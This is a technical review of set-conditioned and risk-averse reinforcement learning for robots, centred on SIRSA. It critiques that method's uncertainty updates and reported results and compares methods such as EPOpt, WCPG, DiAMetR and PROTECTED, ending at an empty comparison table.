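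A separate problem is that taking the standard deviation as the new width shrinks the set even when the standard deviation is correct and the update adds no information. Pegs spread evenly over 14 to 20 have a standard deviation of 1.73, so a set with that width runs only from 15.3 to 18.7. If the next update treats this set as the prior and does the same, the width falls by another factor of $\sqrt{3}$. After ten updates without any information, the width has fallen from 3 to 0.012. For a diamond-shaped set with eight parameters, each update would shrink every width by a factor of 6.7.

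Xie and colleagues' paper describes no safeguard against this, such as a predicted variance, a minimum width or a calibration step, although their code could contain one. Imperfect training may provide some accidental protection. Each training set has only a few sampled contexts, so their average is rarely exactly at the center, and networks trained on a limited number of such sets may disagree about a new one. The recursion also adds sets narrower than the initial ones to the training loss, and the networks' response to those is hard to predict.

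The published results suggest that the sets do not collapse completely. If they did, the choice of $\alpha$ would make no difference, but on the peg task SIRSA had a higher worst-case return at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at $\alpha = 1$. This evidence is weak because the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. In the point-mass task, SIRSA turned more tightly around the obstacle than a robust policy without identification, and sometimes touched it. This could be because the set shrank too far, or because SIRSA narrowed it using real evidence, since each moment without contact rules out the largest obstacles.

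Xie and colleagues report the networks' prediction errors on the point mass as 0.071 for the obstacle's size and 0.035 for its velocity. (These are probably on a rescaled axis, as the obstacle's whole range is only 0.05 wide.) The obstacle's size is indeed harder to identify, but prediction error doesn't measure the width of the set. A direct test would record, just before the arm reaches a box, how wide the set for peg size is and how often it contains the true size.

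### Ways to keep the set honest

The simplest remedy is to have each network predict a variance $\sigma_j^2$ as well as a mean $\mu_j$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train such networks on the loss

$$\frac{\log \sigma_j^2}{2} + \frac{(c - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

A network that cannot avoid large errors reduces this loss by predicting a large variance, while the logarithm penalizes a large variance where the errors are small. On the dataset where the squared-error ensemble's intervals had held 20% of the values instead of 80%, the new intervals were well calibrated. Adding more networks trained by squared error helps less than training a network to predict its own variance. On Boston house prices, going from five to ten squared-error networks improved a score that penalizes misplaced confidence from 17.3 to 10.6 (lower is better), but one network that predicted its own variance scored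 2.6. Xie and colleagues found that 8 or 16 networks did about as well as 4 on the peg task.

For the peg, each network would now predict a mean of about 17 and a variance of about 3. Adding the disagreement between the means gives a total standard deviation of 1.73. SIRSA would have to multiply this by $\sqrt{3}$ to convert it back into a range, which restores the original width of 3. It would also be safer to compute each new set from the initial set and the whole history, because if the history covers several transitions, updating from the previous set counts the same evidence more than once.

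Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, used predicted variances on a real robot that pushes objects whose center of mass is unknown. Before contact, the recent history contains no information about the object, just as it contains none about the peg. Ten networks each predict a mean and a variance, and the total uncertainty adds the average variance to the disagreement. A vision-language model supplies a second estimate from photographs. The system then combines the two, giving each a weight equal to one over its variance:

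$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{image}}/\sigma^2_{\text{image}} + \theta_{\text{motion}}/\sigma^2_{\text{motion}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{image}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{motion}}}$$

While the motion provides little information, the combined estimate $\hat\theta$ depends mostly on the photographs. The success rate rose from 79% with domain randomization to 100% for a T-shaped block weighted at the bottom, and from 23% to 57% for one weighted at the top. Wang and colleagues also found that the spread of the vision-language model's repeated answers was a poor measure of its uncertainty, because the model could be consistently and confidently wrong, so they used its stated uncertainty instead. Their policy receives only $\hat\theta$, so it does not become more cautious when that estimate is uncertain. SIRSA's policy could also use the width.

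A network can also predict quantiles, such as the sizes below which 5% and 95% of the possible pegs fall. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimizes the "pinball" loss, which charges $\tau$ per unit when the prediction $q$ is too low and $1-\tau$ per unit when it is too high:

$$\max\{\tau(c-q),\; (\tau-1)(c-q)\}$$

Without information about the peg, the best quantile predictions are 14.3 and 19.7, so the set stays wide. Quantiles also allow a lopsided set, which would help after an attempt at the near hole rules out one side of the range.

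A more ambitious option is to learn the whole distribution of contexts that fit the observations. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) uses a network to sample possible contexts from a real run, then fine-tunes the policy on those samples. The samples can cover the range from 14 to 20, while a squared-error prediction gives only the middle of that range. The policy maximizes its average return over the samples, so a cautious version would need to use CVaR instead.

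In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) give the agent a full belief, a probability distribution over environments that it updates by Bayes' rule. The agent maximizes the CVaR of its total return, which protects it against both an unfavorable environment and bad luck within that environment. It plans by searching a tree of possible futures, so each decision takes much more computation than a single pass through SIRSA's networks.

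### What SIRSA needs, and what later methods do without

SIRSA needs the true context of every training environment, both as the target for the identification networks and as an input to the critic. A simulator can provide this context, but logs from real robots usually don't include it. SIRSA also needs an initial set at deployment. Nothing in the method rewards exploration, so it relies on the agent learning what it can while doing the task.

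The critic may even discourage exploration. As described in the paper, it takes the state, the action and the true context as inputs, but not the current set. It therefore assigns the same value to a given arm position whether or not the policy has identified the step size. A short test movement that reveals the step size and returns the arm to where it started would be valued as a wasted time step. Bayesian approaches avoid this by treating the physical state and the belief together as one state, which *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) calls the information state. Giving SIRSA's critic the set as an input would bring it closer to these approaches.

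This limitation did little harm in Xie and colleagues' experiments because, by their account, each parameter could be identified either within a single time step or not at all. Many real parameters fall in between. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) gives an example on a real legged robot. Estimating the robot's physical parameters without deliberate exploration improved forward jumping by 39.9% and turning jumps by 35.9%, but did not help it control its body's tilt, probably because its movements had revealed little about the relevant parameters. When the movements were chosen to be informative, the same approach outperformed all the alternatives on that task too. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) continues this line of work with test movements for a real humanoid.

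Both methods explore before the robot starts its job. The arm could also explore beforehand to learn about its step size. It can learn about the peg only by attempting the task, so it still has to be cautious.

Xie and colleagues named training without known contexts as future work. Later methods have made progress on it by learning a latent context, a short list of numbers in which a network summarizes how the current environment behaves. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) trains this summary to help predict what happens next. This improved results by up to 96.4% over methods that ignore the context, and outside the training range it often beat methods that were given the true context values. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead trains the summary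 through the critics' errors, so the summary has to retain whatever matters for the return. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution rather than a single estimate.

Policies can depend too heavily on such summaries. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) therefore sets a random tenth of the summary's numbers to zero, during training and afterward, so that the policy still works when the summary is imprecise. It also puts several runs with identical physics in every training batch. This requires knowing which runs these are, which is easier than knowing the physical values.

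*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents LUCID, the closest later method to SIRSA's combination of learning and caution. LUCID is designed for robots that work from camera images. In one task, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without knowing how oily the spatula is. A world model predicts a distribution over what happens next, and LUCID builds a set of plausible alternatives around that prediction. It excludes outcomes unlike anything in the data and adjusts the set's size with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to make a set contain the truth at a chosen rate. The robot then picks the action with the best worst case. In tests on a real arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13% when LUCID served as a safety filter, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70% when it chose among a policy's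 proposed actions.

LUCID needs neither labeled contexts nor an operator's set, and its calibration step provides a kind of safeguard missing from SIRSA's description. But LUCID's set covers the next transition, so the adversary can choose a new disturbance at every step, whereas a peg's size stays fixed.

Replacing known parameters with latent ones also makes the policy harder to instruct. An operator can say that the pegs measure between 14 and 18, but that range has no obvious translation into the latent values a network learns. Wang and colleagues kept physical parameters so that they could combine the robot's estimates with information from an outside source. A policy that has to accept a different set for each job needs parameters that an operator can specify, so the labels that SIRSA requires in training also make its sets usable at deployment.

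## How well the set-conditioned method works

Xie and colleagues compared SIRSA with six other methods on their four simulated tasks. SIRSA had the highest worst-case score on all four, but its lead over the next-best method was small relative to the variation between training runs. Two of the other methods also had problems unrelated to the number of perturbation sets, so beating them is weak evidence for multi-set training.

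### The test and the competing methods

For each task, Xie and colleagues built 20 new sets centered on contexts absent from training. They drew 50 contexts from each set, ran the policy in each context, and recorded the lowest and average returns. The lowest of 50 sampled returns can be higher than the true worst-case return. They trained ten policies per method from different random seeds. All methods could use the true contexts during training.

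The competitors were:

- **EPOpt**, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, trains one policy on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all training environments. The policy receives no description of its set.
- **WCPG** comes from Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. It gives $\alpha$ to the policy as an input, so one network learns many levels of caution, and it estimates CVaR from a predicted mean and variance of the return. It also trains on the full range without a set.
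- **Set-EPOpt** and **Set-WCPG** are versions of these two methods in which the policy also receives the set, and the CVaR objective applies within each set.
- **System ID** is SIRSA without the CVaR objective, so it maximizes the average return.
- The **ensemble** uses a policy that takes a single context as input. It draws five contexts from the initial set and mixes the five resulting policies equally.
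- The **oracle** is that same policy with the true context as input. It serves as a reference point.

The table gives the average sample minimum with its standard error over the ten policies:

| Method | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 172.2 ± 7.3 | 2272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |
| Set-EPOpt | 37.1 ± 0.5 | 183.1 ± 7.5 | 3806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
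| WCPG | 34.8 ± 0.6 | 165.5 ± 17.7 | 3747 ± 229 | 33.8 ± 7.2 |
| Set-WCPG | 34.7 ± 0.7 | 174.5 ± 10.0 | 3871 ± 207 | 68.3 ± 4.6 |
| System ID | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 174.0 ± 10.8 | 3774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| Ensemble | 36.8 ± 0.3 | 178.0 ± 7.1 | 3988 ± 75 | 45.2 ± 3.0 |
| SIRSA | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 187.8 ± 7.6 | 4146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
| Oracle | 38.6 ± 0.3 | 172.2 ± 4.1 | 4246 ± 59 | 78.2 ± 3.6 |

SIRSA's lead over the best competitor is 0.3 ± 0.4 on the point mass, 4.7 ± 10.7 on Minitaur, 158 ± 135 on half-cheetah and 9.7 ± 6.2 on peg insertion. The errors combine those of the two methods, assuming their training runs are independent. None of the four leads reaches two standard errors. It is mildly encouraging that all four favor SIRSA, and no single competitor comes second on every task. SIRSA clearly outperforms plain EPOpt on half-cheetah and peg insertion.

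The peg scores don't match the paper's description of the task, in which an episode has 50 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. The total can't exceed 50, yet the oracle averages 122. The evaluation presumably used longer episodes or a different reward scale. The methods are still comparable if they all used the same scale, but the scores can't be converted into a number of time steps saved.

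A simpler experiment gives better support for the reasoning behind SIRSA. Xie and colleagues compared System ID with Set-EPOpt on the point-mass task, varying one parameter at a time. When the obstacle's size was unknown, Set-EPOpt had the higher worst-case score (39.4 ± 0.5 against 37.7 ± 0.4), because the policy cannot measure the obstacle without touching it. When the velocity was unknown, System ID scored higher (37.9 against 37.3 ± 0.1), because one time step is enough to identify it. The differences are small, but they match the prediction that caution helps when the policy cannot identify a parameter in time and identification helps otherwise.

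### The widest set, a changing robot and a wrong set

Xie and colleagues ran two further tests on half-cheetah. In the first, the set was the full range of every parameter, which EPOpt and WCPG also trained on. In the second, the simulator redrew the robot's hidden parameters from the initial set every 50 time steps of a 500-step episode.

| Method | Full range | Changing robot |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 1516 ± 253 | not reported |
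| Set-EPOpt | 3360 ± 498 | 4336 ± 247 |
| WCPG | 3598 ± 339 | not reported |
| Set-WCPG | 3055 ± 456 | 3950 ± 486 |
| System ID | 3608 ± 468 | 4277 ± 341 |
| Ensemble | 3619 ± 95 | 4698 ± 31 |
| SIRSA | 4281 ± 73 | 4913 ± 65 |
| Oracle | 4203 ± 91 | 4580 ± 63 |

The paper does not specify whether the full-range scores are minimums or averages. Minimums seem more likely, since every method except SIRSA has a full-range score below its sample minimum on the ordinary sets.

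SIRSA's clearest wins on half-cheetah are on the full range and the changing robot, where it leads the ensemble, the next best method without the true context, by 662 ± 120 and 215 ± 72. Its lead over System ID is larger but much less certain (673 ± 474 and 636 ± 347), because System ID's results vary so much between training runs.

In their talk slides, Xie and colleagues take the second result to show that acting robustly to the worst case suits changing environments. The other scores don't fit that explanation well, because the ensemble has no worst-case objective but did better than Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG, which both have one. The test may also have been fairly easy. With the changes, SIRSA scored no lower than its average of 4872 on the ordinary sets, where the robot stays the same throughout an episode. The new parameters always came from the initial set, so the operator's description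 stayed correct.

In a third test, Xie and colleagues gave each policy a misspecified set that excluded the true context, with every true parameter between 1.25 and 2 times the set's width from its center. As this distance grew, the average return of Set-EPOpt, Set-WCPG and the ensemble fell faster than that of SIRSA and System ID. Because System ID's return also fell more slowly, the advantage comes from identification rather than CVaR. Identification can correct a wrong step size but not a wrong peg size.

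### Why EPOpt scores so low

EPOpt was trained on the full range and scored 1516 when tested on it, the lowest score of any method. Training on too large a set cannot explain this, because the training and test sets were the same.

In this test, Set-EPOpt always receives the same set description, so the extra input carries no information, and EPOpt's network could in principle have learned the same behavior. Set-EPOpt nevertheless scored more than twice as much as EPOpt. WCPG, which receives no set description, also did far better than EPOpt, scoring 3598, so EPOpt's shortfall must come largely from training.

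The scores at different levels of $\alpha$ support this explanation. The table gives the sample minimum on the 20 ordinary sets:

| Task and method | $\alpha$ = 0.25 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 0.75 | $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: EPOpt | 1292 | 1434 | 1863 | 2272 |
| Half-cheetah: Set-EPOpt | 2148 | 2845 | 3246 | 3811 |
| Half-cheetah: WCPG | 3703 | 3724 | 3688 | 3747 |
| Half-cheetah: SIRSA | 3742 | 4126 | 3583 | 4146 |
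| Peg insertion: EPOpt | 0.0 | 11.4 | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| Peg insertion: Set-EPOpt | 22.1 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 67.4 |
| Peg insertion: WCPG | 20.2 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Peg insertion: SIRSA | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 |

Lowering $\alpha$ for EPOpt on half-cheetah reduces both the worst case and the average, although it should raise the worst case and reduce only the average. On the peg task at $\alpha = 0.25$, EPOpt's minimum and average are both zero for all ten policies. These policies failed to learn the task rather than becoming cautious, since a cautious policy would go to the far box and succeed with every peg.

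Rajeswaran and colleagues had found the opposite on their simulated hopper. Training on the worst tenth of runs raised the 10th percentile of returns from 1354 to 2848 and lowered the average only from 3224 to 3063. They also found that selecting the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, so they trained on all runs for the first 100 of 200 iterations. SIRSA has a similar warm-up, but Xie and colleagues describe none for their version of EPOpt.

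Their version also selects its data differently. The original selects from 240 fresh runs of the current policy at each iteration, so a low return usually indicates a hard simulator. Xie and colleagues' version selects from stored transitions. To fill a batch of 100 at $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, it draws 400 and keeps the 100 whose runs had the lowest returns. Many of those runs may date from early training, when the policy did badly even in easy simulators. In the peg task, if at least a quarter of the stored transitions come from runs that never inserted the peg, nearly the whole batch has zero reward, which gives the networks almost nothing to learn from. That would explain the zeros, but nobody has tested it.

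At $\alpha = 1$, EPOpt does no selection and becomes domain randomization, but it still reaches only 2272 on half-cheetah. The critic may be part of the reason, because WCPG's critic takes the context as an input and the paper does not mention such an input for EPOpt's. Without that input, a critic has to average its value estimates over heavy and light robots, which makes them less accurate.

### WCPG's levels of caution

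WCPG's scores on half-cheetah hardly depend on $\alpha$, and its formula for CVaR offers an explanation. Tang and colleagues assume that returns follow a bell curve with mean $Q$ and variance $\Upsilon$, and compute

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\phi(\alpha)}{\Phi(\alpha)}\sqrt{\Upsilon}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Xie and colleagues print the same formula. The standard factor, which *TRC* (2023) gives in a version for costs, is $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$. The two agree only if $\alpha$ is first replaced by $\Phi(\alpha)$, so the printed formula computes CVaR at level $\Phi(\alpha)$ instead of $\alpha$. The four levels that Xie and colleagues tested, from 0.25 to 1, then become 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. Even at $\alpha = 0$ the policy would prepare only for the worse half of outcomes, and at $\alpha = 1$ it would still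 be slightly cautious.

The difference can change which box the arm chooses. Take a set with pegs from 15.2 to 18.8, a near hole that fits pegs up to 17.5, and the earlier payoffs of 40 or 0 in the near box and 25 in the far one. About 36% of the pegs are too large. Xie and colleagues' version takes the mean from the center of the set, where the peg fits, so $Q$ is 40. The standard deviation across the set is 19.2. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the printed formula gives

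$$40 - 0.646 \times 19.2 = 27.6$$

which is above 25, so the arm goes to the near box. The standard factor of 1.271 gives 15.6 and sends it to the far box. The exact CVaR of the near box is 0, since more than a quarter of the pegs fail there.

This matters only if the code follows the printed formula. $\alpha$ is still useful despite the narrow range of levels. In Tang and colleagues' driving simulations, where a car had to turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway, a lower $\alpha$ produced fewer collisions and slower maneuvers. But Set-WCPG is a poor test of how well a strongly cautious, set-conditioned policy can perform.

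The way these methods update the policy may also keep them from finding the one with the best CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites examples by Lim and Malik in which picking the action with the highest CVaR at each step finds neither the policy with the best CVaR over the whole episode nor the best one under a step-by-step definition. The paper describes Tang and colleagues' update as similar to this strategy. SIRSA also updates the policy toward the critic's CVaR at each state, so it may have the same problem, although its CVaR covers contexts rather than all the randomness in the return.

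### Choosing the level of caution after the test

For each method with an adjustable $\alpha$, Xie and colleagues tested four levels and used the best one in their main comparison. They selected it using the same 20 test sets, which inflates the scores. If four settings are equally good, noise will make the top-scoring one look about one standard error better than it is, on average. System ID and the ensemble had only one setting each, so this selection favors SIRSA over them.

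The main results depend little on risk aversion. Of the 20 levels selected for five methods on four tasks, 13 are $\alpha = 1$, which means the policy maximizes an average. SIRSA's reported scores on half-cheetah and Minitaur both use this level. On Minitaur, SIRSA beats System ID and the ensemble only at $\alpha = 1$, where it scored 187.8. It scored 169.1, 167.1 and 149.6 at the lower levels.

SIRSA depends less on the selection on the other tasks. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5 in advance, it would still have had the highest score on the point mass (37.9), half-cheetah (4126) and peg (83.4) tasks. Xie and colleagues also tried estimating CVaR with 25, 50, 100 and 200 contexts on the peg task and found no significant benefit beyond 50.

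At $\alpha = 1$, SIRSA and System ID have nearly the same objective, since both maximize an average return over the narrowed set. As expected, they score almost the same on the peg task (73.5 and 73.7). On half-cheetah, however, SIRSA scores 372 higher (4146 against 3774). This difference must come from chance or some detail of training, since neither method is risk-averse at $\alpha = 1$. System ID's standard error of 318 implies a standard deviation of about 1,000 between policies, so a few failed runs could account for the gap. The gap between these two nearly identical methods is larger than SIRSA's lead over the ensemble, Set-WCPG or Set-EPOpt on the same task.

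### What each part contributes

The full results by level allow a rough separation of SIRSA's three features: the set as an input, identification and caution. EPOpt at $\alpha = 1$ has none of the three features. Set-EPOpt at $\alpha = 1$ adds the set, SIRSA at $\alpha = 1$ adds identification, and SIRSA at $\alpha = 0.5$ adds caution. The change in the sample minimum at each step is:

| Added feature | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
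|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set as an input | +0.8 ± 0.8 | +10.9 ± 10.5 | +1539 ± 313 | +26.1 ± 7.1 |
| Identification | +0.3 ± 0.6 | +4.7 ± 10.7 | +335 ± 250 | +6.1 ± 6.6 |
| Caution ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | +0.5 ± 0.4 | −20.7 ± 12.0 | −20 ± 133 | +9.9 ± 6.5 |

On the peg task, most of the gain comes from giving the policy its perturbation set as input. WCPG also improves, from 33.8 to 68.3, when it receives the set. This is the paper's strongest evidence for multi-set training, because the effect appears in two different algorithms and the right action in this task depends on information the policy cannot get in time.

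EPOpt's much larger gain of 1539 on half-cheetah is less convincing. WCPG gains only 124 ± 309 there from receiving the set, so the larger gain probably has more to do with EPOpt's training problems than with the information. A half-cheetah policy may not need the information much anyway, because the robot's motion already indicates its mass and friction.

The effect of identification is uncertain on every task. The step in the table that adds identification also replaces EPOpt's training procedure with SIRSA's, so it does not isolate the effect of identification. Using System ID instead of SIRSA at $\alpha = 1$ turns the half-cheetah gain of 335 into a loss of 37. The point mass with unknown velocity and the misspecified sets provide better evidence for identification.

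Caution appears to help only on the peg task and perhaps the point mass, which makes sense because Xie and colleagues built these tasks around a parameter the policy cannot safely identify. But even on the peg task, pooling the two lower levels of $\alpha$ and comparing them with the two higher ones gives a difference of only 7.4 ± 4.3, which is suggestive at best.

Xie and colleagues did not test a policy that has SIRSA's critic and CVaR objective and receives the initial set but never narrows it. That comparison would test multi-set robustness without identification, which the paper tests only through Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG. The multi-set objective is also meant to produce one policy that can match robust policies trained separately for each set. The paper did not train these separate policies for its test sets, so the experiments do not show how close SIRSA comes to matching them.

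### Why SIRSA can beat the oracle

SIRSA scored higher than the oracle on Minitaur, on the peg task and in both further half-cheetah tests. An ideal policy that knows the true context could never do worse than one that doesn't, because it could ignore the extra information. But the oracle is a trained network and can fall short of that ideal, so its score is not an upper limit on performance.

Some of these differences may be noise. SIRSA's lead is 15.6 ± 8.6 on Minitaur, 5.2 ± 5.8 on the peg task and 78 ± 117 on the full half-cheetah range. On the peg task, the oracle has the higher average, 122.0 against 109.5, so it does better with most pegs but worse with the hardest ones. One possible reason is that pegs above a certain size don't fit the near hole, so a policy that uses the exact peg size has to switch boxes at exactly that size. A small error sends a slightly oversized peg to the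 wrong box. A policy that knows only a range can avoid this by going to the far box whenever the range includes a peg that might not fit.

The lead over the oracle on the changing robot, 333 ± 90, is too large to attribute to chance. The oracle was trained on robots whose parameters stay constant throughout each episode, so abrupt changes may put it in states it did not encounter in training, such as moving with a light robot's stride just after the body has become heavy. The ensemble also scored above the oracle in this test, although it uses the same underlying policy and has less information. Mixing the actions for five different contexts may have made its gait less dependent on any single context.

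As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a later comparison that includes SIRSA, although an obscure one may exist. All the evidence for the method's performance therefore comes from one group's simulations. Xie and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could rerun the tests with more seeds, a working version of EPOpt and a value of $\alpha$ fixed in advance.

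## Choosing the level of robustness at deployment

The operator of a set-conditioned policy chooses its level of robustness by describing a perturbation set. A wider set makes the policy more cautious from its first action, with no trial runs. But the operator has to know roughly which perturbations to expect, and SIRSA can correct a wrong description only where the policy can identify the parameter. Other methods set the level of robustness after training without such a description. DiAMetR tries out several policies in the new environment and favors the one that scores best. GRAM uses a single policy that becomes more cautious when the robot's motion looks unfamiliar. Post-hoc robustness leaves an ordinary policy unchanged and adds planning with a pessimistic simulator.

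### Trying out policies trained for different shifts

Ajay and colleagues designed DiAMetR for an agent that faces a stream of related tasks, such as finding targets in unknown places, with one or two episodes for each. The agent uses a meta-policy, a network with memory that explores a new task and then acts on what it found. Here a perturbation set contains whole distributions of tasks, namely all those within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training distribution. Training produces one meta-policy per level of $\epsilon$:

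1. Train an ordinary meta-policy on the training tasks and save its experience. This is the policy for $\epsilon = 0$.
2. Fit a generative model to that experience. The model condenses each task into a short list of numbers $z$ and can turn any $z$ back into a task. The training tasks correspond to values of $z$ from a standard bell curve.
3. Choose a larger $\epsilon$ and give an adversary control over the mean and width of the bell curve.
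4. Alternate between improving a new meta-policy on the adversary's tasks and moving the bell curve toward tasks on which that policy scores badly. A penalty grows whenever the curve strays too far from the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other level.

Each meta-policy therefore approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{q:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{train}} \| q) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[J(\pi, z)\right]$$

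where $q$ is the adversary's task distribution. The experiments used nine levels, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. If the adversary moves only the mean of the curve, a level of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.45 standard deviations and a level of 0.8 allows 1.26. For shifts that only change how common the existing tasks are, the adversary reweights 200 training tasks instead, and the levels run from 0 to 0.4.

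The generative model must generate tasks beyond the training range, such as targets farther away than any in training. A generic model did this badly, so Ajay and colleagues built in assumptions about how the tasks vary, namely that the reward peaks around a single location or that the wind adds a fixed amount to every movement. A designer who uses DiAMetR therefore has to know what kind of shift to expect, but not how large it will be.

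At deployment, DiAMetR treats the choice among the nine policies as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a belief about each policy's average return. In each round it draws one plausible value from every belief, runs the policy with the highest draw, and updates that policy's belief with the result. Policies that do badly get fewer and fewer turns. (The paper describes a slightly different rule, which picks each policy with a probability proportional to its estimated return. That rule would never settle. If one policy succeeded 90% of the time and another 60%, the worse one would still get 40% of the turns. The code presumably uses the standard version.)

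Selection takes 250 meta-episodes, or 250 episodes in the wind task and 500 in the others. This is 30,000 time steps for a simple point robot and 100,000 for a four-legged robot. That is a lot of trial and error on a physical machine, but much less than learning from scratch. Soft Actor-Critic needed more than a million steps to solve new point-robot tasks, even when it started from a policy trained on the original tasks.

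Training targets lay within a distance of 0.5 for most of the navigation tasks, and test targets lay in rings up to 0.7 away. Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with three meta-learning methods that do not prepare for shifts. DiAMetR matched or beat them everywhere, and its lead grew with the shift. The other methods could fine-tune on the same 250 meta-episodes that DiAMetR used to choose a policy, but this hardly changed their scores. They had needed about 37,500 meta-episodes to learn the original tasks, so 250 more could not improve them much, because changing a network's weights takes far more data than choosing among finished policies.

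The policies' perturbation sets can overlap or cover separate regions. In DiAMetR, every wider set contains the narrower ones. Ajay and colleagues also trained a variant in which each policy concentrated on its own ring of targets. This variant succeeded almost every time and beat the standard version when all the test targets lay in one ring. When the test targets filled a disc that included the training region, it did no better than the ordinary meta-policy. Separate sets therefore suit an operator whose jobs differ sharply, but they do badly on a job that mixes familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

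### How close together the levels should be

An agent with policies for more levels can match the true shift more closely. In the earlier 100-state example, based on the goal-search model behind Proposition 4.1, using the wrong one of the policies prepared for levels 0.1 and 0.4 raised the cost by up to 16.8. If the agent has both policies and always picks the better one, the largest increase for true levels between 0.1 and 0.4 falls to about 3.4. This occurs at a true level of about 0.21, where both policies have a cost of 69.0 and a perfectly matched policy would have a cost of 65.6.

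The general rule follows from the factor $c + 1/c - 2$ in the proposition, where $c^2$ is the ratio of the odds $\bar\epsilon/(1-\bar\epsilon)$ at the true level to the odds at the prepared one. If the odds at neighboring levels differ by a factor of $\rho$, any true level between them is within a factor of $\sqrt{\rho}$ of one neighbor. The nearer policy therefore has a loss of at most

$$\left(\rho^{1/4} + \rho^{-1/4} - 2\right)\sqrt{\bar\epsilon(1-\bar\epsilon)\,|S_0|\,(|S|-|S_0|)}$$

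The two levels in the example have $\rho = 6$, which makes the bracket 0.20. Spacing the levels more closely, so that each has twice the odds of the one before, reduces the bracket to 0.03 and limits the loss in the example to at most 0.6.

The ratio between neighboring levels is therefore what matters, as Ajay and colleagues point out. A designer limited to four small levels should choose something like 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 rather than equal steps. Their experiments used equal steps, so the level doubles between 0.1 and 0.2 but rises by only 14% between 0.7 and 0.8. This may waste some policies at the top of the range. However, the rule doesn't transfer exactly to the experiments, because they measure shifts by KL divergence, while the model measures them by the fraction of probability moved.

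The bound also covers only the loss that remains after selection. Every extra level adds another policy to try, so selection takes longer. If the agent divided 250 rounds equally among nine policies, each would get only about 28. Extra levels also increase the compute and memory needed for training, since DiAMetR trains all its meta-policies in parallel. In the four-legged robot task, each meta-policy trained for 15.2 million steps.

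*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains on widening sets, but uses the smaller sets to prepare the policy for a single target radius. It treats the radius as a context and increases it only after the policy has made enough progress at the current one. Saving a copy of the policy at each stage would give several policies to choose from at deployment, probably with little overhead.

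### Keeping only policies that add something

A list of radii may yield several policies that behave almost alike. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead choose each new policy for what it would add to the collection. They consider an attacker who distorts the policy's observations, up to a fixed limit. A policy is dominated, and so not worth keeping, if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every possible attacker.

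For example, suppose policy A earns 100 without an attack and 20 under one, while policy B earns 50 and 60. A policy that earns 70 and 40 is dominated, because choosing between A and B by coin toss earns 75 and 40 on average. Policy C, which earns 80 and 50, is not dominated, and if the attacker is active half the time, it averages 65, compared with 60 for A and 55 for B.

The training method, PROTECTED, starts with one policy and then trains a new policy and an attacker together. It trains the new policy to get as much reward as possible under the attacker, and the attacker to find conditions in which the new policy beats the best existing one by the widest margin. PROTECTED then adds the new policy to the collection and repeats the search. In theory it can stop once the margin falls below a chosen tolerance; the main experiments used five policies. Each policy after the first starts from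 the previous one and trains for half as long as the first. Even so, PROTECTED takes about twice as long to train as the methods Liu and colleagues compared it with.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks a policy at random according to a set of weights, which it then updates with a bandit algorithm called EXP3. EXP3 divides the observed reward by the probability of having picked that policy, so that policies it rarely tries are not at a disadvantage. For $K$ policies and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected regret per episode satisfies

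$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]}{T} \;\le\; 2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}} + \mathrm{Gap}$$

Regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The gap is the most that a policy outside the collection could gain over the best one inside it, under any attacker. With five policies and 800 episodes, the bound's first term is $0.2H$, a fifth of the highest possible return. The bound is pessimistic, since the agent identified its best policy within 800 episodes in the experiments, but this does not suggest that selection is ever quick.

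The second term can be stubborn. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any collection of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4. Simulated robots turned out to be much easier, and three policies were enough to beat the other methods under the strongest attack. The table compares the five-policy collection with the best of three single policies trained for the worst case:

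| Robot | No attack: collection | No attack: best single policy | Strongest attack: collection | Strongest attack: best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
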